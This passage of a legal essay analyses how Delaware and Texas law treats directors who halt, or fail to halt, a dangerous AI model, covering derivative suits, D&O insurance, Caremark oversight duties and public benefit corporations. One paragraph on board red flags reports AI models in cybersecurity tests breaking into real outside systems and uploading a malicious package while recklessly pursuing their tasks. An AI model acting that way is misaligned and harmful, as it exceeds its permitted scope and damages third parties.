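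On the third question, the pension fund argued that Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, was too close to Zuckerberg to be independent. Netflix bought advertisements from Facebook, both men had given to the same charitable foundation, and the fund said Hastings favoured founders keeping control. The court found none of this sufficient. By the same reasoning, a director who shares the chief executive's fears about AI, or gives to the same AI safety charities, does not lack independence for that reason alone.

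If a board's minutes admit that the halt will never benefit the company, by contrast, they may support a claim of bad faith against every director who voted for the halt. Minutes are among the records a shareholder can inspect. If the judge agreed that those directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, the suit could go ahead without a demand.

### From the motion to dismiss to a settlement

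The directors will raise all this in a motion to dismiss, before the shareholder can question them or read their email. She has to allege specific facts about individual directors, not just general suspicion. Even if she shows futility, an exculpated director can be dismissed from the case unless she has alleged disloyalty or bad faith by that director. The Delaware Supreme Court established this in *Cornerstone* (2015), so one director's conflict need not keep the whole board in court.

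If the case survives, discovery begins, and the shareholder can obtain messages she couldn't get under Section 220. The researchers who thought the test was flawed might have to testify. The company would also have to produce documents describing what the model can do, and would presumably ask the judge to keep the dangerous details confidential. At this stage the board can still appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it.

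Derivative suits that get this far often settle. A settlement spares the directors a finding of bad faith, and insurers commonly provide most of the money. The court must approve the terms after shareholders receive notice. The money goes to the company, minus a fee for the plaintiff's lawyers. Delaware does not allow a company's charter to make a losing shareholder pay the other side's legal costs, so lawyers who work for a share of the recovery mainly risk their own time and expenses.

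Facebook's $68 million payment suggests that the plaintiff's lawyers might also earn a fee if the AI company restored its model on day 60, with a suit pending. They could claim that their suit was the cause. The company could answer that the suit had no merit when they filed it, or that the board had always planned to resume within 90 days. Minutes with dates for reviewing the halt would support the second answer.

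Some shareholders would prefer a court order restoring the model. *Cooking Caremark*, a law review article, explains that an exculpation clause does not prevent such an order because it covers only damages. But the business judgment rule still applies. The Court of Chancery can hear urgent cases within weeks, but it would be surprising if a judge ordered a company, before trial, to resume selling something its directors thought might be dangerous.

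### Conflicts that would keep a suit alive

A plaintiff's best chance is to find people who gained from the halt. Suppose a director owns $2 million of the company's shares and $50 million of a rival's. If the halt cuts the company's share price by 10% and raises the rival's by 5%, he loses $200,000 and gains $2.5 million. The exculpation clause would not protect him from a claim that he voted for the halt to make that gain. A director who is a partner in a venture capital firm that has invested in several AI developers could have a similar problem, even if he owns no shares in them himself.

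One such director would not normally be enough to make a demand futile, since the other eight could still decide whether to sue him. The risk to the board is greater if a controlling shareholder privately owns another AI company that picks up the customers. He then gains from the halt, and any director who depends on him for a job or a large part of their income may fail the independence test. Five of the nine directors could fail for that reason, and the directors might then have to prove that the halt was entirely fair.

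An executive whose bonus depends on sales of the suspended model loses money by supporting a halt, which makes the decision look more sincere. But if the bonus depends on launching the next model by December, a halt might help the executive earn it by freeing engineers and computing capacity for the launch. The directors who set pay could remove that incentive by adjusting the target before the vote.

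The legal risk from insiders' share sales is easy to overlook. Between the first worrying test result and the public announcement, directors and executives know something that will probably move the share price. If any of them sells during that period, a plaintiff can claim that they profited personally from inside information. The software company UiPath faces a derivative suit that includes such an allegation. Law360's *UiPath Execs, Investor Clash Over Bid To Ax Derivative Suit* describes the argument in the Court of Chancery over whether its board was too conflicted to consider a demand. An AI company should stop its insiders from trading as soon as a halt becomes a serious possibility.

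### Why the 2025 safe harbor mostly misses a halt

The amended Section 144 fits a halt badly, although it seems designed for these situations because it lets disinterested directors approve a decision despite a colleague's conflict. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the section in February 2026 (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). That year's legislation left it unchanged and amended only three other sections of the corporation law (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

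The Delaware Code's safe harbor for directors and officers covers only an act or transaction "involving or between" the company and one of them, or the company and another business in which one of them has a role or a financial interest. A contract to rent servers from a director's other firm is an example. A halt has no other party. A rival may gain customers from it, but no reported decision appears to have settled whether the halt therefore "involves" the rival.

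The conflicted director should still stay out of the vote, because under older case law, approval by an informed and independent majority normally keeps the business judgment rule in place, whether or not Section 144 applies.

The safe harbor would also do little for a board with no conflicts, because it blocks only claims that arise from a conflict. Directors accused of pursuing the wrong goal, or of making the decision in a ten-minute call, would have to rely on the usual defenses.

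Controlling shareholders are the exception. For them, the section covers any act that gives the controller a financial or other benefit that the other shareholders do not share, such as a halt that sends customers to the controller's private AI company. The board could protect the decision by giving a committee of at least two disinterested directors the power to reject the halt. Approval by the other shareholders would also protect it, but a vote takes weeks to organise, while a committee could meet the same evening.

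### Who pays

The exculpation clause is the directors' first protection, but under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* it cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit.

Since 2022, companies have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but only for direct claims. It does not protect officers from suits by the company or derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. A suit over a halt would almost certainly be derivative, so an officer who switched off the model at night after a grossly negligent reading of the test results could owe damages, while equally careless directors who confirmed the decision would owe nothing. The extension also covers only certain officers, mainly the top executives, and may not include a head of safety.

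In practice, the demand requirement also protects the officer who started the suspension, because a board that approved it is unlikely to sue that officer, though a board that thought the officer had panicked might do so.

The company can also reimburse (indemnify) directors and officers. When outsiders sue them, the company may cover legal costs, settlements and damages if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed that their conduct was in, or at least not opposed to, the company's interests. In a derivative suit, the company may cover only legal costs, because otherwise it would win damages from a director and then hand the money back. A director who wins is entitled to reimbursement of legal costs.

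Because a case can last for years, companies commonly agree to pay a director's legal bills as they arrive, which is called advancement. In return, the director promises to repay the money if he or she turns out not to qualify for indemnification. If the charter or bylaws grant the right to advancement, the company generally cannot remove it after the conduct the suit is about. So a new board elected by shareholders angry about the halt usually could not leave the old directors to pay their own lawyers.

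| Who was at fault in a derivative suit over the halt | Damages owed to the company | Legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| A grossly negligent director | None, if the charter has an exculpation clause | The company pays |
| A grossly negligent officer | The officer or an insurer pays | The company may advance them, but needs a court's approval to bear them after a judgment against the officer |
| A director or officer who acted disloyally or in bad faith | The individual pays, unless insurance covers it | As for the negligent officer |

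Delaware lets a company buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance even for liabilities it could not reimburse itself, such as the settlement of a derivative suit. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit, but these exclusions often apply only after a final judgment, which gives defendants another reason to settle.

Insurers have also recently begun to exclude AI. Berkley introduced what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls the first "absolute" AI exclusion. According to Policyholder Pulse, an insurance law blog, it removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". It also excludes claims over statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate or respond to AI risks. A suit over a halted model would almost certainly fall within the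 exclusion, as would most other suits against an AI company's directors, so a policy containing it would be of very little use to them.

Explicit AI exclusions in D&O policies were still rare at the end of July, according to specialists quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026), but Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk* (2026) reported in June that some insurers were developing them. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also reduce cover quietly, by changing definitions and standard forms. Some insurers now sell dedicated AI policies, but a company would need to check that these cover claims against its directors as well as faults in its products.

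A D&O policy normally covers claims made while it is in force, regardless of when the directors acted, so cover for a halt could depend on when the policy is renewed. If a company halts a model in November, renews its policy in January with a new AI exclusion and is sued in March, the directors may have no cover. Many policies let a company avoid this by notifying the insurer, before the old policy ends, of circumstances that could lead to a claim. The board should consider giving this notice when it announces the halt.

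### Ownership thresholds in Texas

Hinshaw & Culbertson's *D&O Liability and Coverage* (2026) lists companies' moves from Delaware to Texas and Nevada among the year's main trends in directors' liability. Texas has made derivative suits much harder to start. Since May 2025, listed Texas corporations have been able to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of their shares, for bringing a derivative suit. Tesla set its minimum at 3% almost immediately. Delaware has no comparable minimum for ordinary corporations, though it sets one for some claims involving public benefit corporations.

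In a company worth $2 trillion, 3% of the shares would cost $60 billion. Only a handful of institutions own that much of any large company, and they seldom bring derivative suits. If a Texas company adopted the maximum ownership threshold of 3%, most of its shareholders could not bring a derivative suit over a halt, even if they had evidence that the directors had acted in bad faith.

Texas also requires every derivative plaintiff to make a demand on the board, however conflicted the board is, and normally to wait 90 days before suing. A shareholder who sent her demand on the day a 90-day halt began usually could not sue until the halt was over.

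### The suits filed so far

There appears to be no news coverage, up to early December 2026, of a shareholder suit over a company's decision to halt, delay or restrict an AI model. This is only weak evidence that shareholders accept such decisions, because companies have voluntarily halted few models, shareholders' demands for company records are usually private, and a small case might attract no press.

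In the closest case found, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown that made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit is a competition claim and does not accuse directors of breaching their duties to shareholders.

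Shareholders have sued AI companies' directors for being too bold in developing AI. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a suit claiming that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop its AI services. On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers over the alleged use of pirated data and people's voiceprints to train its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). His central complaint is that the board ignored warnings while lawsuits against the company piled up, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The allegations in both suits remain unproven.

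## Liability for failing to halt

Phil Rosen's accusation that Alphabet's board ignored warnings was an oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim. The directors in the 90-day example could face one if they voted to keep the model on sale. If somebody then used it to cause a disaster, and the company paid billions to the victims and lost most of its customers, a shareholder could sue on the company's behalf, arguing that the directors should have acted on the test results.

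### Two ways a board can fail

The name comes from Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million in the mid-1990s after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. They settled for better compliance procedures, and the directors paid nothing. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved the settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them.

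Under the rule the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach their oversight duty if they never set up any system for learning about serious risks, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, by Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, calls the resulting lawsuits information-systems claims and red-flags claims, using a later court's terms.

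Both kinds of claim require bad faith, which means the shareholder must show that the director knew she was not doing her job. A director who skims or misjudges a safety report is not liable, even if people die as a result. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but the directors won because they had set up a compliance program and received regular reports on it.

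A director who loses an oversight claim has been found to have acted in bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect them. Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, argues that a company's decision to build or deploy AI therefore exposes its directors to personal liability before anyone has used the system. This overstates the risk for a company that adds a chatbot to its website but is more plausible for one whose main product is an AI model.

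### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. According to a shareholder's complaint, inspectors repeatedly found problems at its plants from 2009 onward, such as condensation dripping into open cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the board's minutes did not mention listeria until February 2015, two days after the company began a recall. Three people died, and Blue Bell eventually recalled all its products, closed all its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its staff.

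In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's case against the directors go ahead. Strine (2019) reasoned that Blue Bell could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream to be safe. Yet the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed to government inspections and the company's safety manuals. Strine answered that these showed only that managers were following routine rules, which did not establish that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

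The parties settled for $60 million in 2020, as Irvin and colleagues report, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* highlights the case's importance for private companies. OpenAI's directors could therefore face an oversight claim even before an IPO.

### Boeing with and without a safety committee

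Boeing's directors had a choice much like the one in the 90-day example because they could have pressed to ground a profitable airplane. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed its nose down. About a week later, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emailed the board that the company believed the fleet was safe. After newspapers reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, he invited the directors to an optional call. At their December meeting, they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters.

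By February 2019 Boeing's own risk assessment had found an unacceptably high risk of catastrophic failure, but managers did not brief the board on it. That month the directors decided to put off any investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Less than a month later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the number of deaths to 346. The board first discussed grounding the planes after the US aviation regulator had done so.

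Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both an information-systems claim and a red-flags claim to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). She found that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. She also found evidence that they knew they were falling short. After the second crash, one director suggested spending a whole meeting on quality and recalled that another company's board had begun every meeting with safety. Another director falsely told the press that the board had considered grounding the planes after the first crash.

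The shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents from Boeing before suing. Under the narrower rules in force since March 2025, they would probably get fewer emails. But Zurn was willing to infer that the board had not discussed safety if the documents did not show it doing so. A board without proper minutes may therefore be unable to show at this stage that it took a warning seriously.

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, and the company created an Aerospace Safety Committee. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and the directors won.

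By then Boeing's safety committee was meeting often, and the board discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders argued that the many reports of manufacturing problems were red flags. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, thought that treating them this way would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." According to one set of reports, workers were still wrongly certifying steps as complete, and efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. She did not count even these reports as a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and had not told the directors that the board needed to act.

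Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, emphasise the value of detailed records showing that the board was engaged. Their firm represented Boeing's directors, but the contrast between the two cases supports their point. For an AI company's directors, asking for regular reports on dangerous capabilities is safer than not knowing about them.

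### Breaking the law and taking a lawful risk

Oversight claims are strongest when the company is breaking statutes or regulations rather than its own policies or industry custom. Blue Bell and Boeing made products under detailed federal safety rules. AI developers face fewer such rules, so a court could treat a decision to keep selling a worrying model as an ordinary business risk.

Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company, sued its directors for neglecting cybersecurity after hackers used its product to reach its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 and observed that no Delaware decision had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though the judge could imagine an extreme case in which a court might. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI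 could provide such a case because some of its risks are so severe. A model that could help to kill thousands of people is a stronger basis for liability than poor cybersecurity, but no court has yet accepted the argument.

Delaware's definition of a red flag leaves some room for liability even when the product is legal. One version that Zurn quotes in the door-plug case covers signs that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma." Another, which she quotes in a footnote, requires obvious and serious legal violations. The difference could decide a case about the 90-day example, in which nobody has suggested that selling the model is illegal. A test showing that the model could cause a catastrophe might be enough under the broader wording but would not be under the narrower one.

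A company that departs from its own safety policy has not necessarily broken the law. An AI developer might have promised to suspend any model that passes a certain test of its ability to help make weapons. If a model passes and the directors leave it on sale, the policy makes it harder for them to claim that they didn't recognise the result as a warning. But a board that openly revises the policy, and records its reasons, has made a business decision. A statute can, however, require developers to follow the policies they publish, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does for the largest developers.

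Directors may not choose to break the law for profit, as Laster stressed in *McRitchie*, and neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause protects those who do. The leading example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 workers. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive dominated the board and knowingly flouted safety laws to cut costs. In 2011 the Court of Chancery thought they could plausibly prove that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. Boeing's shareholders later made a similar argument, claiming that the company's production targets were too ambitious to meet safely or legally. Zurn called the Massey facts extreme, and the shareholders' own complaint showed that Boeing had delayed production increases when problems arose.

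To be liable on this basis, directors must know that they are causing the company to break the law. If the company's lawyers reasonably disagree about whether a new AI statute covers the model, a board that honestly relies on the view that the statute does not apply is in a much better position than Massey's board was, even if a court later rejects that view.

### What a red flag would look like in an AI company's board papers

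AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 that show what a serious warning might look like. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

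Suppose the directors in the 90-day example learn from a two-page memo that the model entered a stranger's computer system, that the same model is on sale, and that engineers do not know whether it would do this while working for a customer. The memo is much closer to a red flag than a quarterly chart showing that the model fails 3% of its safety tests, because it describes a specific event that harmed an outsider and may have violated computer crime law. It is unclear, however, how laws written for human hackers apply to a company whose model breaks in without anyone's instruction.

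The memo would support a claim only if the later disaster was similar enough to the incident it described. A shareholder could directly link the two if the model broke into a hospital's network six months later while working for a customer, but not if a terrorist used it to design a pathogen, because the memo contained no warning of that danger. The directors might also argue that the incident exposed a fault in the company's testing arrangements, not in the product. That argument would be weaker if the engineers had told them, as Anthropic's did publicly, that the model itself had behaved badly.

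Incidents at other companies are weaker warnings, but directors cannot ignore them. Irvin and colleagues expect red-flags claims to become easier as the public learns more about AI's risks. After the 2026 disclosures, directors of any large AI developer would struggle to claim they had never heard of a model escaping a test.

A red flag obliges the directors to respond in good faith, but it does not oblige them to halt the model. They might ask for an investigation, restrict the model's access to the internet and meet again in a week. If they then decided that the model was safe enough to stay on sale, the business judgment rule would normally protect that decision, even if it turned out to be a terrible mistake. The directors would risk liability if they noted the warning and never returned to it.

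In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a similar duty to watch for red flags in their own areas, as Meson explains. A head of safety who knowingly kept an alarming result from the board could breach this duty. But the board normally decides whether to bring such a claim, and in both Boeing cases the claims against officers failed because the shareholders had not shown that the directors were unable to make that decision.

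### How the two risks compare

Directors who study the evidence first have much the same protection whether they halt a model or keep selling it. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, expect courts to protect most strategic decisions about AI under the business judgment rule, but warn that ignoring AI's risks could be an oversight failure.

| What the board did | What a shareholder must normally prove | Does an exculpation clause protect the directors from damages? |
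|---|---|---|
| Halted the model after studying the evidence | A conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence | Yes, if they were only grossly negligent |
| Lawfully kept selling after studying the evidence | The same | Yes, if they were only grossly negligent |
| Ignored a clear warning and kept selling | That the directors knew they were failing in their duty | No |
| Kept selling although they knew it was illegal | That the directors knew it was illegal | No |

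Directors therefore face less legal risk from halting a product carelessly than from consciously failing to consider a halt. The exculpation clause should protect directors who decide on a halt in a ten-minute call, but not directors who refuse to look at the test results because they fear finding a reason to stop selling.

Hindsight also makes directors more exposed for failing to halt a product than for halting one. When a halt prevents a disaster, shareholders see only the lost revenue. After a disaster, investigators publish reports, victims sue and journalists look for everyone who gave a warning. Judges try not to reason backward from a bad outcome, but a shareholder suing over the failure to halt has far more evidence to use.

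A halt can also create a red flag, because announcing that the model may be dangerous shows that the board took the warning seriously. If the board puts the model back on sale after 90 days without reading the investigators' findings, and the model then causes the harm they feared, plaintiffs will use the announcement as key evidence against the directors. Directors who want to resume sales should record what they learned and why they now consider the model safe enough.

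The threat of liability probably doesn't frighten directors much. In *Caremark*, Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Strine lists several failed claims, including one against General Motors' directors after defects in its cars had killed customers, and one against Citigroup's after the bank had lost billions on subprime mortgages. Boeing's settlement was unusually large, but Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) reported that insurers paid it and that the crashes had cost the company more than $20 billion, which means the settlement recovered less than 1.2% of the loss.

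Boards can also satisfy the oversight duty without halting a product. Boeing's directors won the door-plug case because they had a committee, regular reports and managers who were working on the problems. An AI company could have all of these and still keep every model on sale. The duty gives directors a strong reason to learn about a danger and discuss it, but only a weak reason to give up revenue because of it.

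Still, directors may care about more than the damages they are likely to pay. An oversight suit that survives a motion to dismiss can take years and expose their private messages, and a finding of bad faith could end a career. Insurance may also become less reliable. If an AI company's policy contains one of the new exclusions for claims involving AI, its directors might have to pay a settlement like Boeing's themselves.

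## What changes when the company is a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have to connect a halt to their shareholders' interests, though judges will accept a fairly loose connection. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may give up profit to benefit other people and say so openly. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs, so these more permissive rules would apply to a halt by either company.

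### What the statute requires

Delaware has allowed companies to become PBCs since 2013. A PBC can sell shares and pay dividends, and it follows Delaware's corporation law except where sections 361 to 368 provide otherwise. The current text of those sections is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

Under Section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders, or the reduction of a negative effect on them. The second option suits a halt well, because suspending a dangerous model reduces a harm.

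Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could cite those words either to suspend a model that may be dangerous or to keep it on sale because hospitals and security teams rely on it.

Companies can also change the wording of their charters. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared versions of Anthropic's charter and found that in 2021 the company promised AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current wording refers to the long term, which makes it slightly more helpful to a board defending a halt.

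The main duty is in section 365(a), which requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight these interests. Unlike an ordinary board, a PBC's board must treat the interests of employees and the public as worth protecting for their own sake.

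Section 365(b) treats a director who strikes this balance as having met her fiduciary duties if her decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The quoted words are close to the usual definition of waste. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), two Delaware lawyers call the provision a statutory business judgment rule. Unlike the ordinary rule, it does not require directors to have been aiming at shareholder value.

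Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, her failure to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies the company's exculpation clause or decides whether the company may reimburse her. The company's charter can remove this protection. Under the same section, owning the company's shares does not in itself give a director a conflict.

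Under Section 366, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the company assesses its own success. It does not have to publish the report or hire an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it.

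### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

At a company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic briefly was, a 2% stake would be worth $40 billion, so the lower threshold of $2 million applies, which is a millionth of the company's value. Many funds and some wealthy individuals could meet that threshold, and smaller shareholders could combine their holdings.

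OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2% to sue. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and the combined stake of employees, former employees and other investors at 47%, with the OpenAI Foundation holding the rest. Microsoft or the foundation could sue alone. A former employee with $5 million of stock who thought the company had ignored its mission would need many other shareholders to join the suit.

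A shareholder must meet the same share threshold whether she argues that a halt gave too little weight to profit or that continued sales gave too little weight to the public. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) set the threshold only for derivative suits, but the current version covers every type of action to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so she cannot avoid it by suing in her own name.

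The minimum shareholding required to sue over how directors balanced competing interests probably does not apply to a claim that a director voted for a halt to enrich himself. That would be an ordinary loyalty claim, which a holder of one share can bring on the company's behalf. If the complaint also challenged the balancing, a court might have to decide which claims the requirement covers.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company. Anthropic's charter refers to "humanity", but that does not entitle a person who fears that a model will cause a catastrophe to ask a court to make the board withdraw it. Customers and employees are in the same position unless they own enough stock. Somebody injured by the model could still sue the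 company under the same liability rules that apply to any other business.

Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI strayed from its declared duty to humanity. The PBC sections of Delaware law give the attorney general no such role. State attorneys general do supervise charities, and because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, officials in Delaware and California had influence over its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic has no such nonprofit parent.

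### The rescue of MPower

*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (Cook, 2026) was the first case to give Delaware judges occasion to explain PBC directors' duties in a written opinion. In it, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, on July 29, 2026.

MPower had lent more than $600 million and appeared to be nearing profitability in late 2024. But its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was running short. Since October, an investment bank had been trying without success to raise up to $100 million for it at more than $20 a share.

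Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. They first offered $15 million on January 20. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the right to convert the existing debt into shares at $2.04 each. The final conversion price was $2.25, compared with the $15.50 a share that investors had paid in 2021. After conversion, the two firms would own nearly 85% of MPower, leaving all other shareholders with about 15%.

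The board approved the outline terms on January 31 but kept the right to accept a better offer. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a committee of three disinterested directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser. The adviser looked for a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less and opened the company's records to possible investors. When a group of existing shareholders offered to raise $20 million, the adviser turned them down.

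MPower's lawyer and its chief executive thought the shareholders should vote on the deal. In March, shareholders owning more than half of the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a shareholder vote. The two firms agreed to lend about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors and veto important decisions.

Owners of nearly 30% of the stock sued the three committee members for breaching their duties and accused the two lenders of helping them. The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case under which directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price for shareholders.

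Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to maximise the price. Section 365(a) requires them to balance the price against the public benefit and the interests of other people, which they could not do if they had to maximise it.

He left open whether judges should still review such a sale more strictly than an ordinary business decision. Directors may be tempted to favour themselves when control changes hands, whether or not the company is a PBC. Under what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a court might ask whether the directors had balanced the three interests reasonably. In *Decision of first impression*, the law firm Reed Smith advises PBC boards to be cautious until a court settles the question.

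Cook did not need to settle the question, because Section 365(b) protected the committee. He required the shareholders to allege facts showing that one of its conditions had not been met. They had conceded that the committee members were disinterested and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They complained that the adviser should have searched harder for a better deal, but this concerned only the shareholders' financial interests. They had alleged nothing about how the committee informed itself on the other two interests. They also could not show waste, because MPower had received money it badly needed.

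The claim against the lenders failed too. Directors who qualify under Section 365(b) have met their duties, so there is no breach that anyone else could have assisted. Cook contrasted this with exculpation clauses, which may leave other defendants open to liability.

### How far the ruling helps a board that halts a model

The most useful part of the ruling for an AI company is that PBC directors do not have to put shareholders first. Cook applied this to a sale of control, where the duty to shareholders is normally strictest. A judge seems unlikely to impose a stricter duty on a board that suspends one product for 90 days. The ruling also removes the difficulty, described earlier, of halting a model while selling the whole company for cash. A PBC's board could keep the model off the market for the public's sake even if that lowered the buyer's offer.

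The court dismissed MPower's case even though owners of more than half the stock had objected. An AI company's board could likewise continue a halt that most investors disliked, as long as the board stayed in office. The ruling could also protect outsiders who had urged the halt. If shareholders accused a large investor or a safety organisation of helping the directors breach their duties, that claim would fail along with the claim against the directors.

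The requirement to allege something about all three interests may protect directors less than it seems to. A shareholder who argued only that the directors had underestimated the lost revenue might lose, as MPower's shareholders did. Taken literally, though, the same reasoning could protect a board that studied the danger to the public in depth and never asked what the halt would cost. Such a board has hardly balanced the interests, and a later judge could decide that ignoring one completely is enough to lose the protection. The law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* concludes only that a complaint about price alone "may not suffice".

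MPower's directors also had an easier decision to defend than directors who halt a profitable product would. The loan kept the company in business, which helped students as well as creditors, and the dispute was mainly about how much of the company the lenders should get in return. A halt sacrifices revenue for the public's benefit, and Cook did not have to decide how much directors may sacrifice. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco point out that the plaintiffs never challenged the committee's balancing as a whole. The three still expect the courts to give PBC boards significant protection. Their firm is one of those named as counsel in Anthropic's S-1, so they have some interest in that view, but it fits the wording of the statute.

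The test for waste may be more contested in a halt. MPower received a loan in return for its shares, but a company that halts a model receives no money for the revenue it gives up. Its directors could answer that the company still owns the model, that 90 days of investigation have some value, and that reducing a danger to the public is one of the company's purposes. No court has ruled on whether a public benefit counts as something received, but directors have a legal duty to consider it, so it would be odd for a judge to value it at nothing.

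The open question about enhanced scrutiny matters less, because a halt would not normally trigger that standard unless it came during a takeover fight.

Future plaintiffs will probably prepare better than MPower's shareholders, who did not ask for the company's records before suing. They also waited until a later brief to argue that the committee had done no balancing, which was too late. The MPower ruling came from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view.

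### The 90-day halt at a PBC

If the company in the 90-day example were a PBC with a charter like Anthropic's, its directors would want to meet each condition of Section 365(b). The halt involves the balancing duty because it trades revenue for public safety. The company keeps its model and has set an end date, so a shareholder would struggle to argue that no sensible person would approve the decision. The directors therefore need to concentrate on being disinterested and informed.

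The protection applies to each director separately. A director with $50 million invested in a rival would not qualify, but her eight colleagues still could.

To make an informed decision, directors need information about all three interests. Greco and Guarnera recommend that board papers and minutes cover each one, and the law firm Akerman gives similar advice. For the 90-day halt, the papers and minutes could cover the following:

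| Interest | What the directors should find out | What they should record |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' financial interests | Lost revenue, costs that continue, customers who may not return, cheaper safeguards, and what a disaster would cost the company | The expected loss and why they accept it |
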